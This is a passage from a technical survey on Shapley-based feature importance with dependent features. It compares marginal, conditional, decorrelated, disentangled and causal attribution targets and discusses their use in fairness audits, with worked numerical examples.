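where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing $X_S$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The SAGE value of feature $j$ is then the Shapley-weighted average of $I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$, the further reduction from learning $X_j$ when $X_S$ is already known. With squared error, variance takes the place of entropy, and $v(S)$ is the variance of $E[Y \mid X_S]$. Marginal averaging breaks both connections when features are dependent, because it generally turns an optimal model into a restricted model that is no longer optimal.

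### Explaining variance when inputs are dependent

Statisticians reached the same value function from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a computer model's inputs produces uncertainty in its output. They usually have only a function $f$ and a distribution for its inputs, with no outcome to predict. When the inputs are independent, $f$ is the sum of a constant, a main effect for each input and an interaction for each group of two or more inputs. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$. An input's first-order Sobol index is the variance of its main effect, and its total index adds the variances of all interactions involving that input.

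The split fails when inputs are dependent. Owen and Prieur work out its terms for a linear function of two correlated Gaussian inputs. With $f = 2x_1$ and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give $X_1$ a main effect of $2x_1$, which is correct, but they also give $X_2$ a main effect of $1.6x_2$. An "interaction" of $-1.6x_2$ is then needed to cancel it, even though $f$ has no interactions. The mean squares of the three terms are 4, 2.56 and 2.56, which sum to 9.12, although the variance of $f$ is only 4.

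Researchers have repaired the decomposition, but the repair requires the joint density of the inputs to stay above some fixed fraction of what it would be if any two groups of them were independent. This condition excludes any distribution in which some combinations of input values can't occur, and even excludes correlated Gaussians. The resulting importances can also be negative, so an input that $f$ uses can rank below one that $f$ ignores.

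In 2014, Art Owen proposed applying the Shapley formula with $v(S) = \mathrm{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_S])$, the variance that $S$ explains, but his paper covered only independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended the measure to dependent inputs and named it the Shapley effect. Their numerical examples showed that the first-order and total indices can misrepresent an input's influence even when an analyst reports both.

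Owen and Prieur then made the conceptual case for Shapley effects, which exist for any $f$ with finite variance, whatever the dependence among the inputs. The effects can't be negative, because adding an input to a set never reduces the variance the set explains. They are also well defined when some combinations of inputs are impossible. For example, an analyst might predict a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs. No male carries eggs, so the analyst can't vary one input freely while holding the other fixed, but both inputs still have Shapley effects.

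Song and colleagues also found that the scores stay the same if $v(S)$ is instead set to $E[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{\bar S})]$, the average variance that remains when every feature outside $S$ is known. For a single feature, this value is the total index. The scores match because each feature contributes what it would under the first definition if the features were added in reverse order, and the Shapley formula averages over all orders.

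*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Shapley effects with another method for dependent inputs. That method reports several Sobol indices for each input, some that include the effects of dependence and some that exclude them.

### Staying within realistic data

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland applied the conditional argument to single predictions. They wanted $v(S)$ to be as close as possible to $f(x)$ when only the features in $S$ are known, and warned that assuming independence could give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. They tested several ways of approximating the conditional expectation. With three equally correlated Gaussian features and a linear model, all were more accurate than the marginal method once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a simulation with ten skewed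 features, the best reduced the average error from 1.18 to 0.20.

These simulations have the same flaw as Janzing and colleagues' experiments, except that they favor the conditional methods. The "true" values were conditional Shapley values, so the marginal method was bound to do worse whenever the two targets differed. The simulations show which approximations of the conditional target work well, but they can't be used to choose between the targets.

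The two methods can still give very different results in practice. Aas, Jullum and Løland also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts, such as the average balance and the highest number of daily transactions. They sorted related features into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional method was the one that lowered it the most according to the marginal method. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right answer for real data.

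Frye and colleagues argue that explanations should use only realistic inputs. In Janzing and colleagues' example, two binary features are always equal, so the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ make the same prediction on every input that can occur. At $(1, 1)$, marginal scores give all the credit to $X_1$ for the first model and to $X_2$ for the second. Conditional scores split the credit equally for both models, giving each feature ¼. Any two models that agree on all realistic data have the same conditional scores, but their marginal scores can differ.

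This lets a developer hide a model's use of a sensitive feature. If the other inputs determine a person's gender, the developer can replace gender in the formula with a calculation from those inputs. The predictions stay the same for everyone, but the marginal score of gender drops to zero. Frye and colleagues tried a version of this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one in 98.5% of cases. Its marginal score for sex was zero, while the conditional scores of the two models were similar.

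Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional scores could lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a model discriminates. The experiment illustrates the opposite risk, that an auditor who relied on marginal scores could clear a model that had learned to infer sex from other features. But a conditional score for sex can't distinguish that model from one that legitimately uses, say, occupation, which also carries information about sex. A nonzero score gives an auditor grounds to investigate, but doesn't establish that the model discriminates.

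Frye and colleagues' best evidence comes from a test whose right answer is the same under either definition of importance. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made the case an outlier. An isolation forest, a standard method for detecting outliers, classified every case correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five largest scores to the first five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often.

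The marginal method fails here because it creates outliers. If it takes some features from a case whose hidden value is 0 and the rest from a case whose hidden value is 1, the combination looks abnormal even when both cases are ordinary. The forest then classifies the combination as an outlier before the method has revealed any of the five features responsible. The test favors the conditional method in one respect, because being an outlier means breaking the usual relations between features, and marginal averaging ignores those relations.

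### Two copies of one feature

The reply to the unused-feature objection is that a feature the model doesn't use can still carry information. This is easiest to test when $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, since someone who sees only $X_2$ can then predict $f = x_1$ perfectly. Owen and Prieur prove that two features that determine each other always have equal Shapley effects, because adding either one to a set of known features gives the same information. Their extreme case is $f = 10^6x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1 = 10^6x_2$. The first feature has a much larger coefficient and variance, but their Shapley effects are equal because $f$ can be written as a function of either feature alone.

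Aas, Jullum and Løland favor the conditional approach, but they write in an appendix that it would be "very odd" to give a nonzero score to a feature with no influence on the prediction. Yet one of their own simulations has ten equally correlated features, and the tenth doesn't affect the outcome. Even in a perfectly fitted model, learning only the tenth feature's value would change the expected prediction by $9\rho$ times that value, so its conditional score is generally not zero.

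The total Sobol index also uses a conditional expectation, but it is zero for both copies and for any feature that $\mu_0$ ignores. Unused features get credit when conditional expectations are combined with the Shapley formula, which also counts what a feature reveals before the others are known. Someone could therefore accept the argument about best guesses and still think a redundant feature should get no credit.

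When two features are copies of each other, removing either one alone gives a score of zero, and an analyst may wrongly discard both. To measure how much this matters, Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and checked whether the summed scores of the included features correlated with each model's performance. For scores from removing one feature at a time, the correlation was 0.26 on credit data with 20 features, −0.04 on breast cancer data with 50 genes, and −0.45 on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. For SAGE, which averages a feature's contribution over many subsets, the correlations were 0.96, 0.86 and 0.49. The SAGE scores used marginal sampling, so the experiment supports averaging over subsets rather than the conditional expectation itself.

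Sharing the credit also has a drawback, because a feature's rank then depends on how many copies of it are in the data. In the earlier model $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, the information in $X_1$ scores 4 and that in $X_3$ scores 1. If the data contain $k$ copies of $X_1$, each copy gets $4/k$. With five copies, each scores 0.8, and $X_3$ becomes the highest-ranked feature, although the model and the outcome are unchanged. The copies' scores still total 4, so an analyst can avoid this problem by adding up the scores of closely related features, as Aas, Jullum and Løland did with the bank accounts.

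### Scores that change with the population

Conditional scores depend on both $f$ and the data distribution, so they can change when $f$ does not. For $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, the unused feature $X_2$ has a conditional SAGE score of 1.28 when its correlation with $X_1$ is 0.8 and, by Owen and Prieur's formula, 0.18 when the correlation is 0.3. A bank that used the same model in two countries could therefore get a different feature ranking in each. Marginal scores also depend on the population, for example through the average and spread of each feature, but a feature that $f$ ignores gets zero in every population.

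A single conditional score doesn't show which effects produced it. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), each step in the Shapley calculation combines an input's own effect, its interactions with the inputs already known, and the effects of their dependence. If the score of $X_2$ rises from one year to the next, the model may have begun to use $X_2$, or $X_2$ may have become more closely correlated with an input the model already used.

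Frye and colleagues call the marginal explanation of their outlier "unambiguously incorrect", and Jullum and colleagues still write that marginal scores can mislead when features are highly dependent. Gnasso, who also works on the conditional version, takes the milder position that the two expectations define different targets. In Gnasso's view, the conditional one suits questions about which features carry information under the distribution that produced the data, while the marginal one describes the effect of intervening on a model's inputs.

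## Targets that remove the dependence or model its causes

Some researchers reject both the marginal and the conditional expectation. Statisticians have proposed importance scores that are unaffected by correlation between features. Causality researchers argue that an analyst can't handle correlation sensibly without knowing what causes it.

### Correlation as a distortion

In the running example, with $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$, the total Sobol index of $X_1$ is 1.44 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, compared with 4 when they are uncorrelated. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call this shrinkage "correlation bias". For a linear model, the index is $\beta_j^2$ times the part of the variance of $X_j$ that the other features can't predict, so a feature with a large coefficient can have an index near zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that users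 will read this as evidence that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature.

Some authors had suggested that Shapley values solve this problem, because they share credit among correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, disagree. Each copy's share shrinks as the number of copies grows, which can hide a feature that the regression function uses. Shapley values can also promote a feature that it ignores. Suppose that ten features with variance 1 are copies of one another, that $X_1$ has a coefficient of zero and that the other nine each have a coefficient of 1. The variance of the prediction is 81, and every copy gets 8.1, including $X_1$. (The paper's formula for this case gives 100, more than the whole variance, but the correction doesn't affect the argument.)

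They also question the Shapley axioms, which were designed for games. Most subsets of features make poor models, so it is unclear why a feature's importance should depend on what it adds to them. Nor is there an obvious reason for importances to add up when features interact. They propose three other axioms:

- A feature's score is zero exactly when the regression function doesn't use it.
- The score can depend on the distribution of $X_j$ and on that of the other features, but not on how the two are related.
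- In a linear model, the score is $\beta_j^2$.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the second axiom isn't always appropriate, because whether importance should ignore correlation depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves call the third axiom debatable.

### An imaginary population without the correlation

Their decorrelated target is the total Sobol index of an imaginary population. In it, $X_j$ keeps its distribution, the other features keep their joint distribution, and the outcome responds to the inputs as before, but $X_j$ is independent of the rest. With $X_j'$ for an independent draw of the feature,

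$$\psi^0_j = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_0(X_j', X_{-j}) \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

In the running example, the decorrelated score for $X_1$ is the variance of $2X_1'$, which is 4. The scores for $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0 and 1. Marginal SAGE gives the same values here, but the two measures differ when a model uses two correlated features. For $f = 2x_1 - x_2$, the decorrelated scores are 4 and 1 at any correlation, while marginal SAGE gives 2.4 and −0.6 when the correlation is 0.8.

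Verdinelli and Wasserman compare the decorrelated score to a regression coefficient. Correlation between two features doesn't change their coefficients, but it makes them harder to estimate. If two features are exact copies, the confidence interval for the score is infinitely wide. They consider this the right result, because no one could tell from any data which copy matters.

Estimating the target is hard well before that point, because it depends on the regression function at rare combinations of inputs, where a model has little data to fit. The influence function that corrects the estimate also multiplies each observation's prediction error by the density ratio $p(x_j)\,p(x_{-j})/p(x)$, which gives rare combinations more weight. In the running example, an observation with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ gets a weight of about 33, and one with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$ gets a weight of more than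 5 million. For two Gaussian features, the variance of this ratio becomes infinite once the correlation reaches 0.5, so at 0.8 the usual standard error has no finite value to estimate.

In the 2021 simulations, with 10,000 observations and random forests, the confidence intervals contained the true value in 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of runs in four examples. The paper concludes that the target is too hard to estimate without assumptions about the shape of the regression function. It suggests the partially linear form $\mu_0(x) = \beta x_j + h(x_{-j})$, where $h$ can be any function. The target is then $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, which involves no density ratio. The analyst predicts both $Y$ and $X_j$ from the other features and estimates $\beta$ from the two sets of residuals.

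In their formula for $\beta$, a perfect prediction of $X_j$ removes the error, but a perfect prediction of $Y$ doesn't, because mistakes in predicting $X_j$ inflate the denominator and shrink the estimate toward zero. The formula therefore only partly fits their description of the estimator as doubly robust, which means that getting either prediction right is enough.

A version that also lets the effect of $X_j$ vary linearly with the other features did best. Its intervals contained the true value in 85% to 98% of runs when the two predictions came from additive models, but coverage fell to 30% in one example with random forests. If the assumed form is wrong, the score describes the best approximation to the regression function within that form, not the regression function itself.

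By 2023, the two authors were calling the correction for correlation "a Faustian bargain", and they didn't recommend their own decorrelated target for general use. They instead recommended dividing the total Sobol index by the variance of $X_j$ that the other features can't predict. This normalized index is $1.44/0.36 = 4$ for $X_1$ in the running example, and it always equals $\beta_j^2$ in a linear model. It is easy to estimate and uses only combinations of feature values that occur. In nonlinear models, however, correlation can still distort it. If the outcome is $X_1^2$ plus noise and $X_1$ has correlation $\rho$ with $X_2$, the normalized index is $2 + 2\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 3.28, while the decorrelated score is 2.

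They also suggest removing the feature together with those most correlated with it, adding them to the group one at a time. This doesn't require redefining importance. In the running example, removing $X_1$ alone increases the loss by 1.44, and removing $X_1$ and $X_2$ together increases it by 4.

### Independent latent variables

*Disentangled Feature Importance*, which Wasserman also wrote, with two coauthors, removes the correlation in a different way and treats unused features in nearly the opposite way. The 2023 axioms require a feature to get zero importance if the regression function does not depend on it, whereas the newer paper's goal is to credit a feature for any predictive signal it carries, even if other features carry the same signal.

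The method has three steps. It first converts the features into latent variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_d$ that are independent of one another. The conversion uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. The second step computes the total Sobol index of each latent variable,

$$\phi_{Z_k} = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-k})\big], \qquad \eta(z) = E[Y \mid Z = z].$$

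Because the latent variables are independent, correlation can't shrink these scores. The third step carries the scores back to the original features. If $S_j(z)$ is the expected value of $X_j$ given $Z = z$, then

$$\phi_{X_j} = \sum_k E\Big[\mathrm{Var}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-k})\,\Big(\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial z_k}(Z)\Big)^2\Big].$$

A feature therefore gets a large share of a latent variable's importance if it responds strongly to that variable.

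For Gaussian features, optimal transport to independent standard Gaussians gives $X = \Sigma^{1/2}Z$, where $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix. In the running example, this means

$$X_1 = 0.894Z_1 + 0.447Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 0.447Z_1 + 0.894Z_2, \qquad X_3 = Z_3.$$

The model becomes $1.789Z_1 + 0.894Z_2 + Z_3$, so the latent scores are 3.2, 0.8 and 1. The squares of 0.894 and 0.447 are 0.8 and 0.2. $X_1$ therefore gets $0.8 \times 3.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 2.72$, $X_2$ gets $0.2 \times 3.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.28$, and $X_3$ gets 1.

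These are exactly the conditional SAGE values. For any linear model of two standardized Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$, both methods give the first feature

$$\big(1 - \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\big)\beta_1^2 + \rho\,\beta_1\beta_2 + \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\beta_2^2.$$

The Shapley formula treats the two features alike by averaging over both orders, and the symmetric square root does so by giving each feature a matching latent variable. With more features, the two methods no longer give the same values. If three features have pairwise correlations of 0.5 and the outcome is $X_1$ plus noise, the latent method assigns $X_1$ an importance of 0.796, while conditional SAGE assigns it 0.806. The difference is small, but it shows that the two targets are distinct even for linear models.

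A larger problem is that many sets of independent variables can represent the same features, and the data don't determine which to use. The paper also allows the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, which builds the latent variables one feature at a time. It can keep $X_1$ as the first latent variable and use the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ can't predict as the second, or it can start from $X_2$. In the running example, the formula above then gives:

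| Latent variables | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric square root | 2.72 | 1.28 | 1 |
| One at a time, starting from $X_1$ | 4 | 2.56 | 1 |
| One at a time, starting from $X_2$ | 2.16 | 2.56 | 1 |

In the last row, the feature the model ignores ranks first. Only the symmetric version gives scores that add up to 5. Exact copies raise the same difficulty. The paper treats the shared value of two identical features as a latent variable and gives each feature the full score, so for $f = 2x_1$ each copy would get 4. The symmetric square root would give each copy 2.

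By default, the method uses a form of optimal transport with an added penalty that spreads each input over a range of latent values. The penalty guarantees a unique solution, even for features with only a few possible values, but its strength also affects the scores. The paper acknowledges that the method defines a family of targets, one for each choice of transport cost, latent distribution and penalty. It recommends reporting this choice, which it compares to choosing a loss function. The comparison seems generous, because analysts usually have a practical reason to prefer one loss function, but few will have any reason to prefer one set of latent variables.

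In return, estimation is easier than for the decorrelated target. The function $\eta$ averages the regression function over real inputs, so the analyst needs no predictions at combinations that don't occur. The paper proves that the estimated feature scores are approximately normal in large samples, with a standard error from the influence function. The proof requires the errors in the regression function, the transport and the transport's derivatives all to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. It also requires a smooth transport and a nonzero score. The paper's coverage table doesn't test this result, because all eight features in it have zero importance. Nominal 90% intervals for those features contained zero in 90% to 100% of runs.

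The paper's main application is to 611 HIV samples, with 832 features that might predict resistance to an antibody. Groups of features describing the antibody's binding site and the nearby sugars on the virus were correlated with one another, and several got significant scores. Scores based only on each group's unique information might have been low for some of these groups because of the overlap between them. The paper also warns against treating a high score as a sign that a feature is indispensable.

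### Interventions on the features themselves

Janzing and colleagues derived the marginal expectation by intervening on the inputs of the algorithm, which leaves the real features untouched. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, intervene on the real features instead. They use

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big],$$

and let the features outside $S$ respond to the change. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, setting $X_1$ shifts the distribution of $X_2$, but setting $X_2$ does nothing to $X_1$.

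To see how this assigns credit, let $X_1$ be standard Gaussian, and let $X_2$ equal $0.8X_1$ plus independent noise, scaled so that $X_2$ has variance 1. For the case $(1, 1)$, the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ predicts 3, and its average prediction is 0. Setting $X_1$ to 1 raises the expected prediction by 1 directly and by another 1.6 through $X_2$, whose expected value rises by 0.8. Setting only $X_2$ to 1 raises the expected prediction by 2.

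If $X_1$ comes first, it gets 2.6 and $X_2$ gets the remaining 0.4. If $X_2$ comes first, it gets 2 and $X_1$ gets only its direct effect of 1, because $X_2$ is already fixed. The causal Shapley values are the averages, 1.8 and 1.2. The score of $X_1$ combines a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0.8, which is half of the 1.6 that passes through $X_2$. The score of $X_2$ is entirely direct.

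The same correlation could arise because $X_2$ causes $X_1$, or because an unmeasured variable causes both. The table gives the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ under each assumption. The last row uses asymmetric Shapley values, which place causes before their effects.

| Method | $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Conditional | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.4, 1.6 |
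| Causal | 1.8, 1.2 | 0.6, 2.4 | 1, 2 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 2.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 2.8 | 1.4, 1.6 |

The data alone can't distinguish the three columns, since all of them imply the same Gaussian distribution. Yet the causal and asymmetric scores rank $X_1$ first in one column and $X_2$ first in the others. An analyst who assumes the wrong causal direction can therefore rank the inputs incorrectly.

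Heskes and colleagues argue that the added knowledge is worth supplying, because people explain an event by comparing it with what would be normal. Their example is a model trained to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. It made similar predictions for an October day and a December day in 2012, both at about 13 degrees Celsius. Marginal scores were almost the same for the two days and attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. They did not reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Causal scores attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and differed between the days.

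With their method, the analyst sorts the features into ordered groups, such as season before weather, but doesn't need a complete causal graph. For each group, the analyst also decides whether any remaining correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from features that influence each other. The required distributions then reduce to ordinary conditional ones, so the analyst still has to estimate how the features depend on one another. The bicycle example assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian.

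### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already brought causal knowledge into the Shapley formula by changing the feature orders it averages over. They keep the conditional expectation but drop the symmetry axiom, which requires two equally informative features to share credit. They argue that if one feature completely determines another, an analyst may want to give the cause all the credit. Their main version averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. An analyst who knows just one causal relation can use it and leave the other features unordered.

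They tested this on a neural network that predicts income from census data. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, including marital status, education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary conditional score but the largest asymmetric score, because it helps to predict several of the later features and the asymmetric score credits sex with everything it reveals about them.

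One weakness of asymmetric Shapley values is that they depend on the causal order even when the causal effect is zero. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature gets a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$, the asymmetric values change to 0 and ½. Neither feature alone changes the expected output, so whichever comes second gets all the credit for the interaction. Causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each.

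Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticize both methods. Asymmetric scores never give a cause credit for what it adds in combination with its effects. Causal Shapley values include cases where the analyst sets $X_2$ to its observed value without setting $X_1$, even though $X_1$ helped to produce that value. Their own method, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of to whole features. In the chain above, the arrow from $X_1$ to the model and the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ are separate, so the analyst can switch on either one without the other.

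DAG-SHAP is meant to credit each feature only for what it contributes itself, including what it passes on through other features. In the chain, $X_1$ accounts for 0.8 of the value of $X_2$, so $X_2$ contributes only 0.2 of its own. By that standard the scores should be 2.6 and 0.4, the same as the asymmetric ones. DAG-SHAP and the asymmetric method should differ when features interact, because the arrows from $X_1$ and $X_2$ into the model have no required order. The DAG-SHAP paper presents it as the only method with all four of the properties the paper considers essential. But two of those properties express the paper's objections to the earlier methods, so the result won't persuade someone who doesn't share those objections. DAG-SHAP also requires the individual arrows between features, while the earlier methods need only a partial order.

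### Explaining the outcome with experiments

All these causal scores describe how a model's prediction would respond to changes in the world, and the actual outcome might respond differently. Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, study the outcome directly. Write $Y(w)$ for the outcome that a person or object would have if an experimenter set its features to $w$. For a set of features $S$, their target is

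$$\xi_S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(Y(X) - Y(X_S', X_{\bar S})\big)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_S'$ is a fresh, independent draw of the features in $S$. It measures how much the outcome would change if the experimenter replaced those features and left the others alone.

Zhang and Gao assume that the features are independent of one another and that everything else affecting the outcome adds a term that the features don't change. Under these assumptions, the target equals the total Sobol index divided by the variance of $Y$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were independent in the running example and the noise had variance 1, the score of $X_1$ would be $4/6$, or two thirds. The independence assumption suits experiments that assign each feature at random. Zhang and Gao apply their measure to an experiment on public attitudes toward admitting immigrants.

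Independence also makes the estimates more precise. An ordinary influence function allows for dependence between features, which adds variation unrelated to the target. Zhang and Gao remove that variation and prove that the resulting estimator's variance in large samples is never larger than the ordinary estimator's. They also add a randomization test of whether a score is zero. The experiment has already removed the correlation between features, so their estimator doesn't need to correct for it. They note that when features are dependent, identifying the target generally takes further assumptions, such as one about how a person's outcomes under different feature values are related.

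## Which question the user is asking

Janzing and colleagues and Frye and colleagues each defend one expectation as the right choice in general. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. They call marginal scores true to the model, because only inputs that the model uses can get credit, and conditional scores true to the data, because they reflect how the features vary together. They attribute to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) the suggestion that having two versions is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values, and they reject it. They offer one case study in favor of each version.

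### Advising a loan applicant

In the case study that favors marginal scores, a bank has rejected an applicant who wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or by conditional score. Then they set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking, because conditional scores give some credit to features the model barely uses, and changing those features has little effect on the prediction.

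The marginal ranking had to perform best in this experiment. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting feature $j$ to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly the marginal score $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, and no other ranking can lower them faster. The experiment therefore shows how large the marginal ranking's advantage is, but it supports marginal scores only if applicants can change one input without changing the others.

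Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, agrees that each expectation is "the right answer to a different question", but treats advice to applicants as a causal question. Watson cites a proof by Karimi and colleagues that advice which ignores causes is guaranteed to work only if the features the applicant changes don't affect any others. In the earlier chain where $X_1$ causes $X_2$, an applicant who needs a high prediction and follows the marginal scores of 1 and 2 would raise $X_2$, although raising $X_1$ by one unit would increase the prediction more, because $X_2$ rises with it. Marginal scores suit someone who can edit the application form, but an applicant who has to change their own circumstances needs a causal model.

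### Finding the genes behind a drug response

The other case study concerns biologists who want to know which genes determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes determined it. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores, once using marginal scores and once using conditional scores. However many top-ranked genes were counted, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did.

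The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops a gene that affects the response, only the conditional score for that gene can be nonzero.

This advantage comes from the lasso's mistakes. If the model had equaled the regression function, the marginal scores would have been nonzero for exactly the 40 right genes, while the conditional scores would also have been nonzero for genes merely correlated with them. Chen and colleagues' follow-up supports this explanation. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, the marginal scores identified more of the right genes. Switching to the elastic net worked about as well as using conditional scores, and it took seconds rather than the six hours the conditional calculation took on a laptop.

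"True to the data" also covers more than one question. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, and also whether a biomarker is still worth measuring once all the others are known. A feature can meet either condition without meeting the other, so the doctor can't use a single score to answer both questions. The doctor also can't use either answer to decide what to treat, since treating a symptom that predicts a disease doesn't cure the disease.

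### Auditing a model that ignores a protected attribute

Suppose a lender records each applicant's group and neighborhood, both coded 0 or 1, with each value equally common. Neighborhood matches group for 90% of applicants. The model approves everyone from neighborhood 1 and nobody else. It ignores group, but it approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. For an approved applicant from group 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5. The first three rows of the table divide that difference of 0.5 between the two features, and the last row gives a score for the whole population.

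| Target | Group | Neighborhood | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0.5 | Does the model use group as an input? |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.2 | 0.3 | Does group carry information about the decision? |
| Asymmetric conditional SHAP, group first | 0.4 | 0.1 | How far is this group's approval rate from the overall rate? |
| Total Sobol index of the decision | 0 | 0.09 | Does group help to predict the decision once neighborhood is known? |

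Causal Shapley values equal the conditional scores if a person's group influences where they live, and equal the marginal scores if a hidden common cause explains the correlation between the two.

A marginal score of zero for a protected attribute doesn't rule out discrimination by the lender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as that attribute, and that a model trained on them arguably still discriminates directly.

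The conditional scores show that group is informative, but they depend on which features the auditor lists. If the auditor leaves group off the list, the score of neighborhood rises from 0.3 to 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in a model that predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model didn't use body mass index, but when they added it to the list, it received a conditional score and the other features looked less important.

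COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, raises the same problem. Race is not one of its inputs, so any method that works by changing inputs must give race a score of zero. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, instead averaged the tool's predictions over defendants who matched on the known features. They could do this because features such as race, age group and number of prior convictions have only a few categories. Among 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida, with predictions coded 1 for "will reoffend" and 0 otherwise, race raised the prediction for every Black defendant, by 0.067 on average, and lowered it for every White defendant, by 0.101 on average. These scores don't show whether the difference is unfair, which depends partly on the long-disputed question of how to compare error rates between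 groups that reoffend at different rates.

Watson used data from the same source and concluded that the marginal expectation suited the audit best. Watson had trained a new model to imitate the COMPAS scores, with race as an input, and wanted to know what that model had learned, whereas Mase and colleagues were studying the decisions of a proprietary model they couldn't query.

Limited access to the model can determine which kind of score to use. Models that make identical predictions on the available data can have different marginal scores. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) therefore conclude in *ExplainerPFN* that an auditor who has only the inputs and predictions can coherently aim only for scores that are true to the data. An auditor with full access can report both kinds. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a way to separate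 the model's contribution from that of the dependence between features.

The difference between asking about the data and asking about one model matters more when the model is retrained. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if ZIP code and income are strongly correlated and about equally predictive, retraining the same model with a different random seed could move ZIP code from third place to eighth. The paper calls audits based on such rankings unreliable and recommends averaging over many trained models. Averaging makes sense for a user who wants to learn about the data. But for a regulator examining the one model that a bank uses, each audit could be correct about the model it examined, because the two models may rely on different inputs.

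Neither expectation can prove that a model treats groups equally. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives the example of a model that is linear in $X_1$ and ignores a protected feature $X_2 = X_1^2$. The marginal score of $X_2$ is zero, although the distribution of the predictions still varies with it. If $X_1$ is symmetric around zero, the conditional score is also zero, because the average prediction is the same at every value of $X_2$ and only the spread differs.

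An auditor who wants to know whether groups get different decisions should compare the decisions directly. *FairLint-DL* (2026) measured both feature importance and group differences in predictions on census data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favorable predictions was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. The paper attributes the gap to features correlated with race.

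### How people use the scores

The arguments so far concern what users ought to want. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested how much the different scores help people who make decisions with them. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets covering maternal health, consumer credit, home equity loans, income and card fraud.

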